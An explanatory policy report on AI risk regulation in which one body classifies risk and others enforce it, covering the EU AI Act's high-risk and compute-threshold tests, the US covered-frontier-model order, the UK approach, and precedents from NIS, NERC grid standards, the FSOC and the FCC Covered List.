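# When one agency classifies AI risk and others enforce it: how coordination fails and how to design against it

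## How AI risk came to be classified in one place and enforced in others

Laws that regulate artificial intelligence by risk sort AI systems or models into classes by the harm they could do, and attach heavier duties to the higher classes. Lawmakers often have one body classify and another enforce the duties. In the European Union, the European Commission interprets the test for "high-risk" AI, and authorities in the 27 member states enforce the rules on firms whose systems meet it. In the United States, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are unusually capable of hacking, and other departments have tasks that build on that decision.

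In a split regime, one body (the classifier) decides the risk class or writes the test for it, and other bodies (the enforcers) inspect, issue orders or impose fines based on that class. Finance, critical infrastructure and cybersecurity had split regimes before AI law existed, and much of what is known about how they fail comes from those fields.

### What each job involves

The body that classifies AI risk can look at the use (sorting job applications), the product that contains the AI (a surgical robot), or what a model can do whatever its use (finding and exploiting flaws in software). It then has to draw a line between risk classes, and someone has to apply that line to real cases. Sometimes the classifying body does so itself through a designation, a formal decision that a named firm, product or model belongs in a risk class. Under self-classification, the firm applies the test to its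 own product, and an authority may check the answer later. A class that is too high burdens a harmless product, while one that is too low removes the duties altogether, often without any enforcer hearing of the case.

An enforcer has to find out who sells a product, obtain documents, test the product, decide whether the firm has broken a duty, and issue an order or fine that will hold up in court. Under the EU AI Act, this work falls mostly to national market surveillance authorities, which can request documents, evaluate AI systems already on the market and impose fines (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). The Commission has comparable powers over general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and go into many products. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover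 or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Classifying AI risk and enforcing the rules call for different people. An engineer who can build a good test of hacking ability doesn't need to know how to serve an order on a bank. Technical skill also doesn't confer legal authority. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that EU-wide enforcement still needs national authorities when it involves coercive measures on national territory.

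### Why lawmakers separate them

Few people can test an advanced AI model well, and a government that spreads them thinly gets little from them. In the AI Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, EU lawmakers gave this reason for supervising general-purpose models centrally. *Recital 162*, published on the European Commission's service desk, cites the need to make the best use of "centralised Union expertise". *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began. That is enough for only one specialist in each of the 27 member states, with nine left over, which supports the lawmakers' reasoning.

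In the United States, the scarce knowledge concerns cyberattacks, and much of it is secret. That may explain why an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the final decision on which models count. The law firm Ropes & Gray singled out this choice in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

Enforcing AI rules also takes inspectors, legal powers and familiarity with the firms, which sector regulators (authorities responsible for one industry, such as banking, energy or medicines) already have. Banks, for example, already answer to financial supervisors for their internal risk management, including when they use AI. EU lawmakers therefore wanted the same supervisors to enforce the AI Act in their own field. They gave coherence as the reason in *Recital 158*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. A new AI authority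 would have had to send a second set of inspectors into the same banks.

The remaining motive for a single classifier is uniformity. A company that sells one recruitment program across Europe would face 27 definitions of "high-risk" if each EU country wrote its own. A single classifier avoids this, at least on paper. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), from May, address both companies and market surveillance authorities, with the stated aim of uniform application. The guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, in *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, expects national authorities to follow them.

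Scarce expertise and the need for uniform rules favour a strong central authority, while the existing powers of sector regulators favour leaving matters with them. Splitting classification from enforcement is one possible compromise. For general-purpose models, the EU instead combined the two jobs. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk, and it alone enforces the duties that follow. The jobs are split again once another company builds that model into a product.

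### The split in the EU, the US and the UK

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sets out its four levels of risk, from nine banned practices down to uses with minimal or no risk. A high-risk AI system is either a safety part of certain regulated products or meant for a listed sensitive use, such as scoring exams, sorting CVs or judging creditworthiness. The Commission interprets these categories and national authorities enforce them, while the AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. In July 2026 an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the AI Office's supervision to AI within very large online platforms and to many systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, built the underlying model. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into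 force* lists the exceptions, among them financial institutions, law enforcement and AI that falls under product legislation. Member states have been slower to set up their side of enforcement. They had to name their authorities by August 2025, but Marcelin found that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27. The high-risk rules themselves apply only from December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline current to October 2026. The Commission was already questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents in November 2026, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

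In the United States the split comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, uses a classified test to determine when a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". The Treasury leads a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helps bodies such as rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools, and the Justice Department prosecutes AI-assisted hacking. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, but the order creates no mandatory licence, so the label alone doesn't oblige them to do anything. Its practical meaning is hard to judge from outside, because the White House finalised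 the voluntary framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not establish which models the framework covered, though he was willing to call it a de facto licensing system.

The United Kingdom has the loosest version. In its March 2023 white paper, the government proposed five non-binding principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, and left existing regulators to apply them. It proposed no new AI regulator, as the IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* notes. Ministers have since asked 19 regulators, from the Civil Aviation Authority to the Pensions Regulator, to publish a plan for safe AI innovation and report on progress every year, according to the UK government's *How will regulators enable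 safe AI-powered innovation*. The AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, evaluates advanced models. It has access to some of them before release, but only because developers cooperate. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would consider compulsory testing before deployment if it proved necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*. Britain therefore has a body that tests models and regulators that enforce rules, but no classifier in the strict sense, because no law turns the institute's findings into duties for a regulator to enforce.

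### Three ways a split regime fails

A gap occurs when a risk has been classified but no agency acts on it, because none has the knowledge, power or staff to do so. Suppose a national agency classifies software that advises on insulin doses as high-risk, and a developer releases such a program as a free app for people caring for relatives at home. The medicines regulator has power only over devices sold to hospitals and pharmacies, and the consumer safety agency only over physical goods. Both agree with the classification, but neither has the power to remove the app, so it stays available.

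The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a similar phrase for a different problem. It warns that the American scheme could have "coverage gaps" if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. In such cases the risk may never be classified, so there is nothing to hand over, and better coordination between agencies cannot solve the problem.

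Inconsistent interpretation occurs when enforcers reach different results from the same rule and similar facts. For example, a rule might cover AI with a "material influence" on hiring, and a program might rank applicants for a human recruiter, who chooses among them. Country A's authority reasons that recruiters rarely look past the first page of a ranking, so it treats the program as high-risk. Country B's authority reasons that a person makes the decision, so it does not. Both readings fit the rule's wording. EU lawmakers evidently expect this problem, since in the Digital Omnibus they urge authorities to avoid "inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement".

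Inconsistent interpretation can arise even inside schemes that authorities set up to help firms comply. A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop or test an AI system under an authority's supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) raises the possibility that the authorities running national sandboxes will interpret the Act differently from one another and from the technical standards that firms elsewhere follow.

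Regulatory arbitrage is the failure that firms cause on purpose. A firm changes its legal form, location or description to fall under a lighter regulator or class, without lowering the risk. For example, a lender whose AI system scores loan applicants, a high-risk use, might move the system to a subsidiary and rename it a "customer engagement tool" that merely decides who sees a loan offer. The model, the data and the people turned away would stay the same. If the lender instead stopped using the score to refuse anyone, the system would also leave the high-risk class, but that would be compliance because the danger would be gone too. The same 2025 paper warns of "sandbox arbitrage", in which providers shop for the most convenient sandbox. The failures reinforce each other, since firms have a reason to move once they know that two authorities read a rule differently.

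### What the losses add up to

When one agency classifies AI risks and others enforce the rules, each handover between them can lose some of the risks, and modest losses compound. The figures below are illustrative, not measurements.

| Step | Chance of success | Risks left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier puts the risk in the right class | 0.9 | 900 |
| The classification reaches an enforcer | 0.9 | 810 |
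| The case falls within the enforcer's powers | 0.8 | 648 |
| The enforcer reads the rule as intended | 0.8 | 518 |
| The enforcer acts | 0.7 | 363 |

Multiplying the success rates of the five steps (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7) gives about 0.36, so the regime deals with little more than a third of the risks even though each step works at least 70% of the time. A gap is a loss at the second, third or fifth step, and inconsistent interpretation is a loss at the fourth. Arbitrage can cause losses at several steps, since a firm may avoid either the risk class or the regulator.

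Perfect classification would raise the total only from 36% to 40%, while an enforcer that always acted would raise it to 52%. A government that tries to fix a weak regime by refining its definitions may therefore gain less than it would by making enforcement more reliable.

Multiplying the five figures assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that a risk that has passed one step is as likely as any other to pass the next. (If each figure were the success rate among only the risks that had passed the earlier steps, the product would be exact without this assumption.) Without independence, the same figures could mean that the regime deals with anywhere from 10% to 70% of risks. It deals with 70% if every risk lost at an earlier step would have been lost at the last step anyway, and 10% if no risk would fail more than one step.

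Failures are more likely to overlap, because some risks are hard for everybody. Suppose half the risks are familiar and pass the five steps with chances of 1, 1, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.9, while the other half are novel and pass with chances of 0.8, 0.8, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.5. The averages match those in the table. The regime now catches 47% of all risks, which looks like an improvement, but it catches 81% of the familiar ones and only 14% of the novel ones. The higher total hides the misses among novel risks, which matter especially for AI because new capabilities are much of the reason for having the rules.

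Correlation also affects how much a second enforcer helps. If two enforcers receive the same classification, each with the probabilities in the table, and their failures are independent, at least one acts on 58% of the risks. If they always fail together, for example because both lack the same specialists, the figure stays at 36%. In either case, it cannot exceed the 90% of risks that the classifier got right.

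Firms also affect the odds that each step succeeds. A company with something to hide looks for the country, legal form or description that makes a step most likely to fail, so an enforcer's average success rate will overstate its success against the companies most determined to evade it.

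## Writing the test that decides what gets classified

A firm that wants to escape a duty can try to avoid the classification that triggers it, and its chances depend on the kind of test the lawmaker has written. There are four main kinds. A numerical threshold covers everything above a set quantity, such as a number of megawatts, employees or computing operations. A closed list covers only the uses it names. Case-by-case designation leaves each decision to an authority, and self-classification leaves it to the firm.

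| Test | What it costs | Who can apply it | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical threshold | Little per case, but errors on both sides of the line | Anyone who has the figure, which may be only the firm | Badly, if technology changes the link between the number and the risk |
| Closed list of uses | Long negotiation at the start, then disputes about the wording | Firms and enforcers, usually with lawyers | Old entries last, but new uses stay outside until someone adds them |
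| Case-by-case designation | Staff, evidence and perhaps litigation for every case | Only an authority with expertise and access to the facts | Each decision is fresh at first and goes stale as the product changes |
| Self-classification | Little for the state until it starts checking | The firm | Only as well as the rule that the firm applies |

Firms that classify themselves still need a test to apply, which can be a numerical threshold, a list or a loose standard. The results differ a great deal depending on which is used. Much of the evidence comes from two older cybersecurity regimes, one for essential services in Europe and one for the North American power grid.

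### How 28 states counted their essential operators

The EU's 2016 directive on the security of network and information systems (the NIS Directive) required "operators of essential services" to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. It listed seven sectors (energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure) and left each member state to identify the operators on its own territory. The state first listed the services it considered essential. It then looked for organisations that provided one of them, depended on computer networks to do so, and would cause significant disruption if an incident stopped them. EUbusiness (2019) gives the example of a state that counts every water distributor supplying more than 5 million cubic metres a year as an operator.

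The European Commission's *Assessing the consistency of the approaches taken by Member States* (2019) found that Cyprus had identified 20 operators and Finland 10,897, with an average of 633. Without Finland, whose method brought in a very large number of health providers, the average falls to about 205. The median state, France, had 127. The other states' counts still vary widely. The Netherlands, with about 17 million people, named 42 operators, while Estonia, with 1.3 million, named 137.

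Different thresholds account for part of the spread. Computers use the domain name system to find web addresses. On the thresholds alone, a company hosting records in that system for 60,000 domains was an essential operator in Austria, Ireland, Malta, Slovakia and Sweden, but not in Denmark, Germany, Poland or the United Kingdom. Some states also measured different things. For the exchange points where internet networks meet, Germany counted the connected networks, Malta used market share and Lithuania used the number of inhabitants. One state combined seven factors in a single formula.

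The lists of services also varied, from 12 entries to 87. Some of this variation only reflects how finely countries divided services, since Estonia's single entry for electricity may cover as much as Bulgaria's six. Countries with longer lists did not necessarily register more operators. Poland listed 87 services and registered 142 operators, while Finland listed 20 and registered nearly 11,000. But some differences affected who was covered, since Denmark listed electricity production and Portugal did not, so a power producer could have duties in Denmark but none in Portugal.

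Eleven states added sectors of their own, such as data centres, insurance and waste water. These additions explain very little of the gap in the counts, because they brought in only 157 operators, compared with almost 16,000 in the seven listed sectors. They mattered more to the firms concerned, such as an insurer that had duties in one country but not in another.

States were also slow to report. Only 15 of the 28 had sent substantial data by the November 2018 deadline, and five had still not finished when the Commission published its report in October 2019. The directive required states to consult one another about firms that operated across borders, but only two did so comprehensively, and some treated the names of their operators as classified. States did not have to give the Commission the names, so it could count the operators but not check whether a state had picked the right ones.

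The 2019 report fed into the Commission's review of the directive, according to a paper from the Council of the EU. The replacement, Directive (EU) 2022/2555 (NIS2), took most of the choice away from the states, which had to apply it from October 2024. A firm in a listed sector is now covered automatically if it has at least 50 employees, or if its turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. Some providers, including domain name system providers, are covered whatever their size, so the host with 60,000 domains now falls under the law in all 27 countries.

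The size rule also misclassifies some firms, because size is only a rough guide to importance. A furniture maker with 60 employees that sells surplus power from its rooftop solar panels fits the legal definition of an electricity producer. The EU's method of measuring firms also counts the staff of linked companies, so a ten-person subsidiary of a large group may count as large. The rule can also miss small organisations that matter. The 2019 report had already warned about small clinics and emergency services whose failure could cost lives, and about small suppliers on which a whole chain depends. NIS2 lets states include small firms that are the sole provider of an essential service, which restores some of the national judgement that the size rule removed. Germany's implementing law lets firms leave out activities that are negligible beside the rest of their business, but it sets no numerical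 threshold for "negligible". These exceptions correct some of the errors but make the rule less uniform.

### When grid operators chose their own critical assets

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces cybersecurity standards for the power grid, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The first mandatory set, from January 2008, required each firm to devise its own risk-assessment method and use it to identify its "critical assets", meaning facilities whose loss or damage would affect the reliability of the grid. Most of the security requirements applied only to computer equipment associated with a critical asset, so a firm that identified no critical assets had few requirements to meet.

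*Critical Cyber Asset Identification* (Assante, 2009), a letter to the industry from NERC's chief security officer, reports the results of a NERC survey covering the second half of 2008. Only 31% of firms had identified at least one critical asset, and 23% had identified associated computer equipment. Assante did not find the overall figure alarming in itself, because many of the firms were small and owned nothing essential to the grid. He was more worried that only 29% of the firms that owned or operated generating plants, and fewer than 63% of those that owned transmission lines, had identified a critical asset.

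He explained that engineers plan a grid to survive the sudden loss of its most important single component, so each plant or substation looks dispensable on its own. But an attacker who gets into a network can disable many sites at once or operate equipment in harmful ways. Assante thought that many firms had started by assuming nothing was critical and then added assets one by one. He suggested that they instead assume everything was critical until they could rule it out. Firms also had a financial reason to list few assets, since each one listed brought costs, but we can't tell from the survey whether they acted on that motive or out of honest engineering habit.

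FERC (2009) called the results a significant concern and noted that the standards left firms considerable discretion. It had already told NERC to arrange outside review of the firms' lists. Reviewers would have had to check the judgement of hundreds of firms, each with its own method. NERC instead proposed 17 fixed criteria in 2011, and FERC approved them in *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2012). The criteria classed power plants of 1,500 megawatts or more as critical, for example, along with transmission facilities operating at 500 kilovolts or more.

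The utility Hydro-Québec objected that voltage and megawatts do not show whether the grid depends on a facility, and wanted firms to be able to use their own risk assessments alongside the fixed criteria. NV Energy, another utility, objected that the criteria would bring in sites whose protection offered only marginal value. FERC replied that firms' own methods generally did not identify critical assets adequately. It pointed to control centres, from which operators run the grid. Firms had identified 425 of them as critical, and the new criteria would identify 553, or 74% of the total, which implies that firms had identified about 57%. The increase alone doesn't prove that the additional 128 were critical, because the criteria define which assets count as critical. But a single intrusion into a control centre can reach many sites, which is the danger Assante had described.

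Firms still classified themselves under the new rules, working through the criteria as a checklist every year, but they could no longer devise their own method. The European Commission drew a similar conclusion about the NIS Directive in 2019. It reasoned that explicit rules should lead authorities and firms to similar lists, provided that the fines are high enough to make firms come forward.

Fixed criteria need updating, though. FERC treated the 2012 criteria as an interim step, and the standard now sorts computer systems into low, medium and high impact. In March 2026 FERC (2026) approved another revision, under which a control centre scores points for every transmission line it controls, with more points for higher voltages. The threshold between low and medium impact is now 6,000 points. NERC chose that figure after a field test and reported on the test in January 2023, more than three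 years before FERC's approval. The test covered 22 firms on both sides of the threshold and found none whose loss would have harmed the grid enough to merit the medium class, so the threshold may still be too strict. The revision also redefined "control center", because firms had disagreed about whether the term meant the ability to operate equipment or the authority to do so.

### Article 6 of the EU AI Act

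For high-risk AI systems, EU lawmakers combined a closed list with self-classification. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, works through Article 6 as follows.

1. The provider checks that the product is an AI system at all. The Act's definition turns on whether software infers from its input how to produce an output, so some automated decision software falls outside.
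2. Under Article 6(1), the system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, and if those laws require an outside body to assess the product. Both conditions must hold. An AI safety part in a machine that the manufacturer may certify alone does not become high-risk by this route.
3. Under Article 6(2), the system is high-risk if its intended purpose matches a use listed in Annex III.
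4. Article 6(3) lets the provider opt out if a listed system poses no significant risk, and Article 6(4) requires it to document its reasons first.

Annex III covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement, but only the uses listed within each area count as high-risk. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes, for example, that the biometrics list includes systems that identify people remotely but not those that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be.

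The third step depends heavily on intended purpose, which the Act defines by what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider might therefore avoid the high-risk classification through careful wording. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 try to limit this. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough. For example, a system would still be high-risk if its terms forbade hiring decisions but its sales material featured a recruiter using it.

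Customers can also move a system into the high-risk class. If a company turns a general-purpose chatbot that was not high-risk into a tool for ranking job applicants, the company may take on the provider's obligations. A customer who misuses a product is a harder case, because the Act treats foreseeable misuse as outside the intended purpose.

The draft guidelines also treat several AI systems as one when their combined output materially influences a decision about a person, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. If one program extracts facts from a CV, another scores them and a third drafts the shortlist, the developer could not call each program harmless on its own. The same reasoning extends to AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with little human involvement. Keeping a human in the loop does not change the class either, because human oversight is one of the duties that come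 with a high-risk classification. On that reading, the two national authorities that disagreed about a CV-ranking program in the earlier example would both have to treat it as high-risk.

Because the test depends on how a system is used, the same technology can fall into different classes. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classes an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk. An agent that answers customers' questions may have nearly the same design, but it is not high-risk unless it feeds into decisions on credit or insurance. When an agent is built on another company's general-purpose model, the model and the system are regulated separately, with different duties and perhaps different companies responsible for them.

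The list will become outdated as new uses appear. The Commission has to review Annex III every year, and it can add uses through a delegated act, which the Act lets it adopt without a full new law. According to Lewis Silkin's summary, the Commission's first report named candidates including AI companions, mental health chatbots, debt collection and tenant screening. Until the Commission adds tenant screening, a landlord's screening program stays off the list even if it closely resembles a credit-scoring program, which is on it.

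Guidance also takes time. Datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the legal deadline for the guidelines as 2 February 2026. The European Commission published its draft on 19 May and extended the consultation by four weeks to 23 July. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. In September, the Commission's service desk page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still described the text as a draft, and the final version does not appear to be out as of early December 2026.

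### The 10²⁵ line for general-purpose models

For general-purpose AI models, the EU combined a threshold with designation. Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

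A developer estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved in practice, known as utilisation. With a peak speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, 2,000 chips would reach the threshold after about 86 days at 30% utilisation, or 43 days at 60%. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on adapting frontier models, relied partly on measured utilisation and arrived at a total about 2.2 times higher than a uniform 30% would have given. The difference doesn't change the class of its larger model, which took about 4.6 × 10²³ operations, less than 5% of the threshold. It could decide the class of a model near the threshold, and the regulator largely depends on the developer's own figures, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out.

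*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends computation as a test because it is objective and can be applied early. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before the model exists, while tests of what a model can do come later and cannot cover every possible danger. The white paper concedes, however, that better training methods would soon make any fixed threshold outdated.

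The threshold of 10²⁵ operations now errs in both directions. One error is that it includes models no longer near the frontier. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the threshold reflected 2023 technology and that tens of models would probably cross it in the coming months. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made a similar complaint about an American proposal with the same cutoff. He put the leading models at around 10²⁷ operations, 100 times higher, and warned of costs for smaller developers, according to *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes).

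The threshold also leaves out capable models. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. A model that took 10²⁵ operations to train in 2023 could then be matched in 2026 with about 3.7 × 10²³, and the presumption would not apply to the newer model even though it was equally capable. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who identify four ways to reach frontier ability below the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and spending more computation when the model answers questions. The Act's threshold counts only the computation used in training, so it leaves out the last of these entirely.

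Changing the threshold can fix only one of these errors at a time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. That would release the weaker models but still miss efficient ones below the threshold. Lowering it would capture efficient models but keep the weaker ones in the class. The right direction depends on what the class is for. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes. On that definition the threshold should rise as the frontier does, because a model that led the field in 2023 no longer matches the leaders. If the concern is a fixed danger, such as help with making a pathogen, the threshold should fall, because more developers can reach that ability with less computation. Article 51(3), reproduced on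 ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but it gives no formula for doing so.

An internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and put the broader criteria for systemic risk further back, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and national governments had asked for one. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in September, according to *Beyond Training*.

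The Act allows exceptions to the threshold in individual cases. A provider whose model is above it can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model whose training took about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold.

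Of the two corrections, the one above the line is easier to use, because the provider has the evidence and a strong motive to produce it. Below the line, the Commission has to notice the model, gather the evidence and defend the decision with its small evaluation unit. A capable model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations avoids the extra EU duties unless it meets the capability test by another route or the Commission designates it. The covered-frontier-model label in the United States relies on a direct test of cyber ability instead of using computation as a proxy, but the test is classified, so a developer can hardly apply it to its own model.

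## Giving a classification legal force

Lawmakers decide what legal effect a classification has, and they have four main choices. A classification can bind the enforcers, stand until an enforcer rebuts it, serve only as advice, or create no duties. A utility that classed a power plant as critical had to meet security requirements as a result, but a developer takes on no requirements when the NSA labels its model a covered frontier model.

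### How much an enforcer has to accept

If a label is binding, the enforcer must treat the firm or product as a member of the class and apply the duties that come with it. No enforcer can reopen the classification, so a firm gets the same answer everywhere and no enforcer can drop a case because it disagrees with the label. But the enforcer must also act on the classifier's mistakes, even when it can see that the product is harmless. A binding label also gives the firm a strong reason to sue, and a classifier that expects a lawsuit may spend years on each case.

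A rebuttable label lets the enforcer depart from the classification if it has good evidence. This improves accuracy only if the enforcer corrects more mistakes than it introduces. Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier is right 90% of the time. If the enforcer overturns 60% of the wrong labels and 2% of the right ones, accuracy rises to about 94%. If it overturns 80% of the wrong labels but also 20% of the right ones, accuracy falls to 80%. With a classifier this accurate, the enforcer must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong label as a right one for rebuttal to improve accuracy. This is a reason to set a demanding standard of proof. But if the standard is very demanding, an enforcer with few technical staff could never meet it, and the label would in practice be binding.

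Advice is quicker than a binding classification. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI are advisory, and the Commission can revise them without a new law. But an enforcer may ignore the advice, or follow it in easy cases and depart from it in hard ones, where uniformity matters most.

A label with no duties attached is the easiest to create, and it can still be useful, for example in helping officials decide which models to watch. It can fail because nobody acts on it, or because officials use other powers, or the threat of them, to make firms treat it as binding. Those firms then bear the burden of a binding label without the hearing, written reasons or right of appeal that a law would normally provide.

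### The Financial Stability Oversight Council

In American finance, one body's classification of a firm can legally bind another body to regulate it. In 2008 the insurer AIG came close to collapse, and the government committed about $182 billion to rescuing it. AIG's insurance regulators did not supervise the subsidiary whose derivatives had nearly ruined it. Congress responded in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 by creating the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. The Council can designate a non-bank financial firm if distress at the firm, or the nature of its business, could threaten the country's financial stability. Two-thirds of the voting members must agree, including the Treasury secretary. The Federal Reserve, which has one of the Council's ten votes, must then supervise the firm and apply stricter standards, even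 if it voted against designation.

Under guidance from 2012, the Council first looked for firms with at least $50 billion in assets that also crossed one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt. It then studied the data that regulators already held, and finally asked the firm for more. A firm could demand a hearing before the Council and, if it lost, go to court within 30 days. The Council designated only four firms through this process.

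| Firm | Designated | Designation ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | The Council withdrew it after AIG had shrunk |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | The Council withdrew it after GE had sold most of the business |
| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018 | The Council withdrew it after a new analysis |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | A court struck it down |

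GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, is the best evidence that a binding label can reduce risk. The Council removed its designation after it cut its assets by more than half and relied less on short-term borrowing. GE's shareholders also wanted a simpler company, though, so the designation was probably not the only cause of these changes. The Council also removed Prudential's designation, even though the insurer had grown since it was designated in 2013. The statutory test had not changed, but the Council, by then under a Treasury secretary from another party, relied largely on a new assessment of what would happen if Prudential had to sell assets quickly.

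The Federal Reserve also struggled to write suitable rules for the designated insurers. It was used to supervising banks, and bank capital rules suit insurers poorly. It proposed special standards in June 2016, nearly three years after the first designations, and had not completed them when the last designation ended. The Fed supervised AIG for four years and Prudential for five, but never applied the full set of stricter rules that designation was supposed to bring. A law that obliges an agency to accept a case does not ensure that the agency has suitable rules to enforce.

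### Why MetLife won

MetLife, the largest American life insurer, sued in January 2015. On 30 March 2016, Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington struck down the company's designation for three reasons.

1. **The Council had departed from its own guidance.** The 2012 guidance listed factors that bear on how much damage a firm's distress would do, such as its size and its ties to other firms. It also listed factors that bear on how vulnerable the firm is to distress, such as its borrowing. With MetLife, the Council assumed the distress and studied only the damage. An agency may change its policy if it admits the change and explains it, but the Council maintained that it had changed nothing.
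2. **It had not estimated the damage.** Council staff had added up what other firms stood to lose if MetLife failed, without working out how much they would really lose or whether such losses would hurt the wider economy. Collyer did not accept a total of exposures as a prediction.
3. **It had refused to consider cost.** She relied on a 2015 Supreme Court ruling that an agency with a broad instruction to act where "appropriate" must normally weigh the costs. She added that the expense of designation might itself make MetLife more vulnerable.

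The first reason is open to challenge. The test in the Dodd-Frank Act is whether a firm's distress could threaten the system, which is naturally a question about the consequences of distress. Few people thought AIG likely to fail until shortly before it did, so a test that starts with the likelihood of failure might miss the firms that matter most. The government appealed, but after the change of administration the two sides agreed to end the case in January 2018, so no higher court settled the point.

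The Council has since tightened and then loosened its conditions for designating a firm. In December 2019 it decided to look first for risky activities across the whole market and to ask existing regulators to deal with them. It would designate a single firm only if that failed, and only after assessing how likely the firm was to get into trouble and whether the benefits justified the costs. In November 2023 the Council, under a new administration, dropped the order of priority and both assessments. In December 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Council to consider whether regulation was itself holding back growth. The Council has not designated a firm since MetLife.

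An agency that wants its classifications to hold up in court therefore needs a method it can follow in every case. The Council lost partly because it did less analysis in 2014 than it had promised in 2012. An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake if it promised to estimate the probability of a catastrophe before designating a model, since nobody has a reliable way to make that estimate.

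### The FCC's Covered List

American telecommunications law splits the two jobs more sharply. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps a "Covered List" of communications equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. A 2020 law bars the FCC from judging the danger itself and requires it to act on determinations from national security agencies, the Commerce Department or an interagency body with security expertise, or on a list that Congress wrote into a 2018 defence law. Listing originally barred phone companies from spending certain federal subsidies on the equipment. The Secure Equipment Act of 2021 then made the FCC stop approving new covered equipment, and almost any device that emits radio signals needs that approval before a company can sell it in the United States.

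The FCC is good at enforcing the ban because it already approves equipment and knows the manufacturers, while the security agencies know about espionage. But the 2018 law covers video cameras from the Chinese manufacturers Hikvision and Dahua only when customers use them for purposes such as public safety or the surveillance of critical infrastructure. The FCC therefore had to define "critical infrastructure" to enforce the ban.

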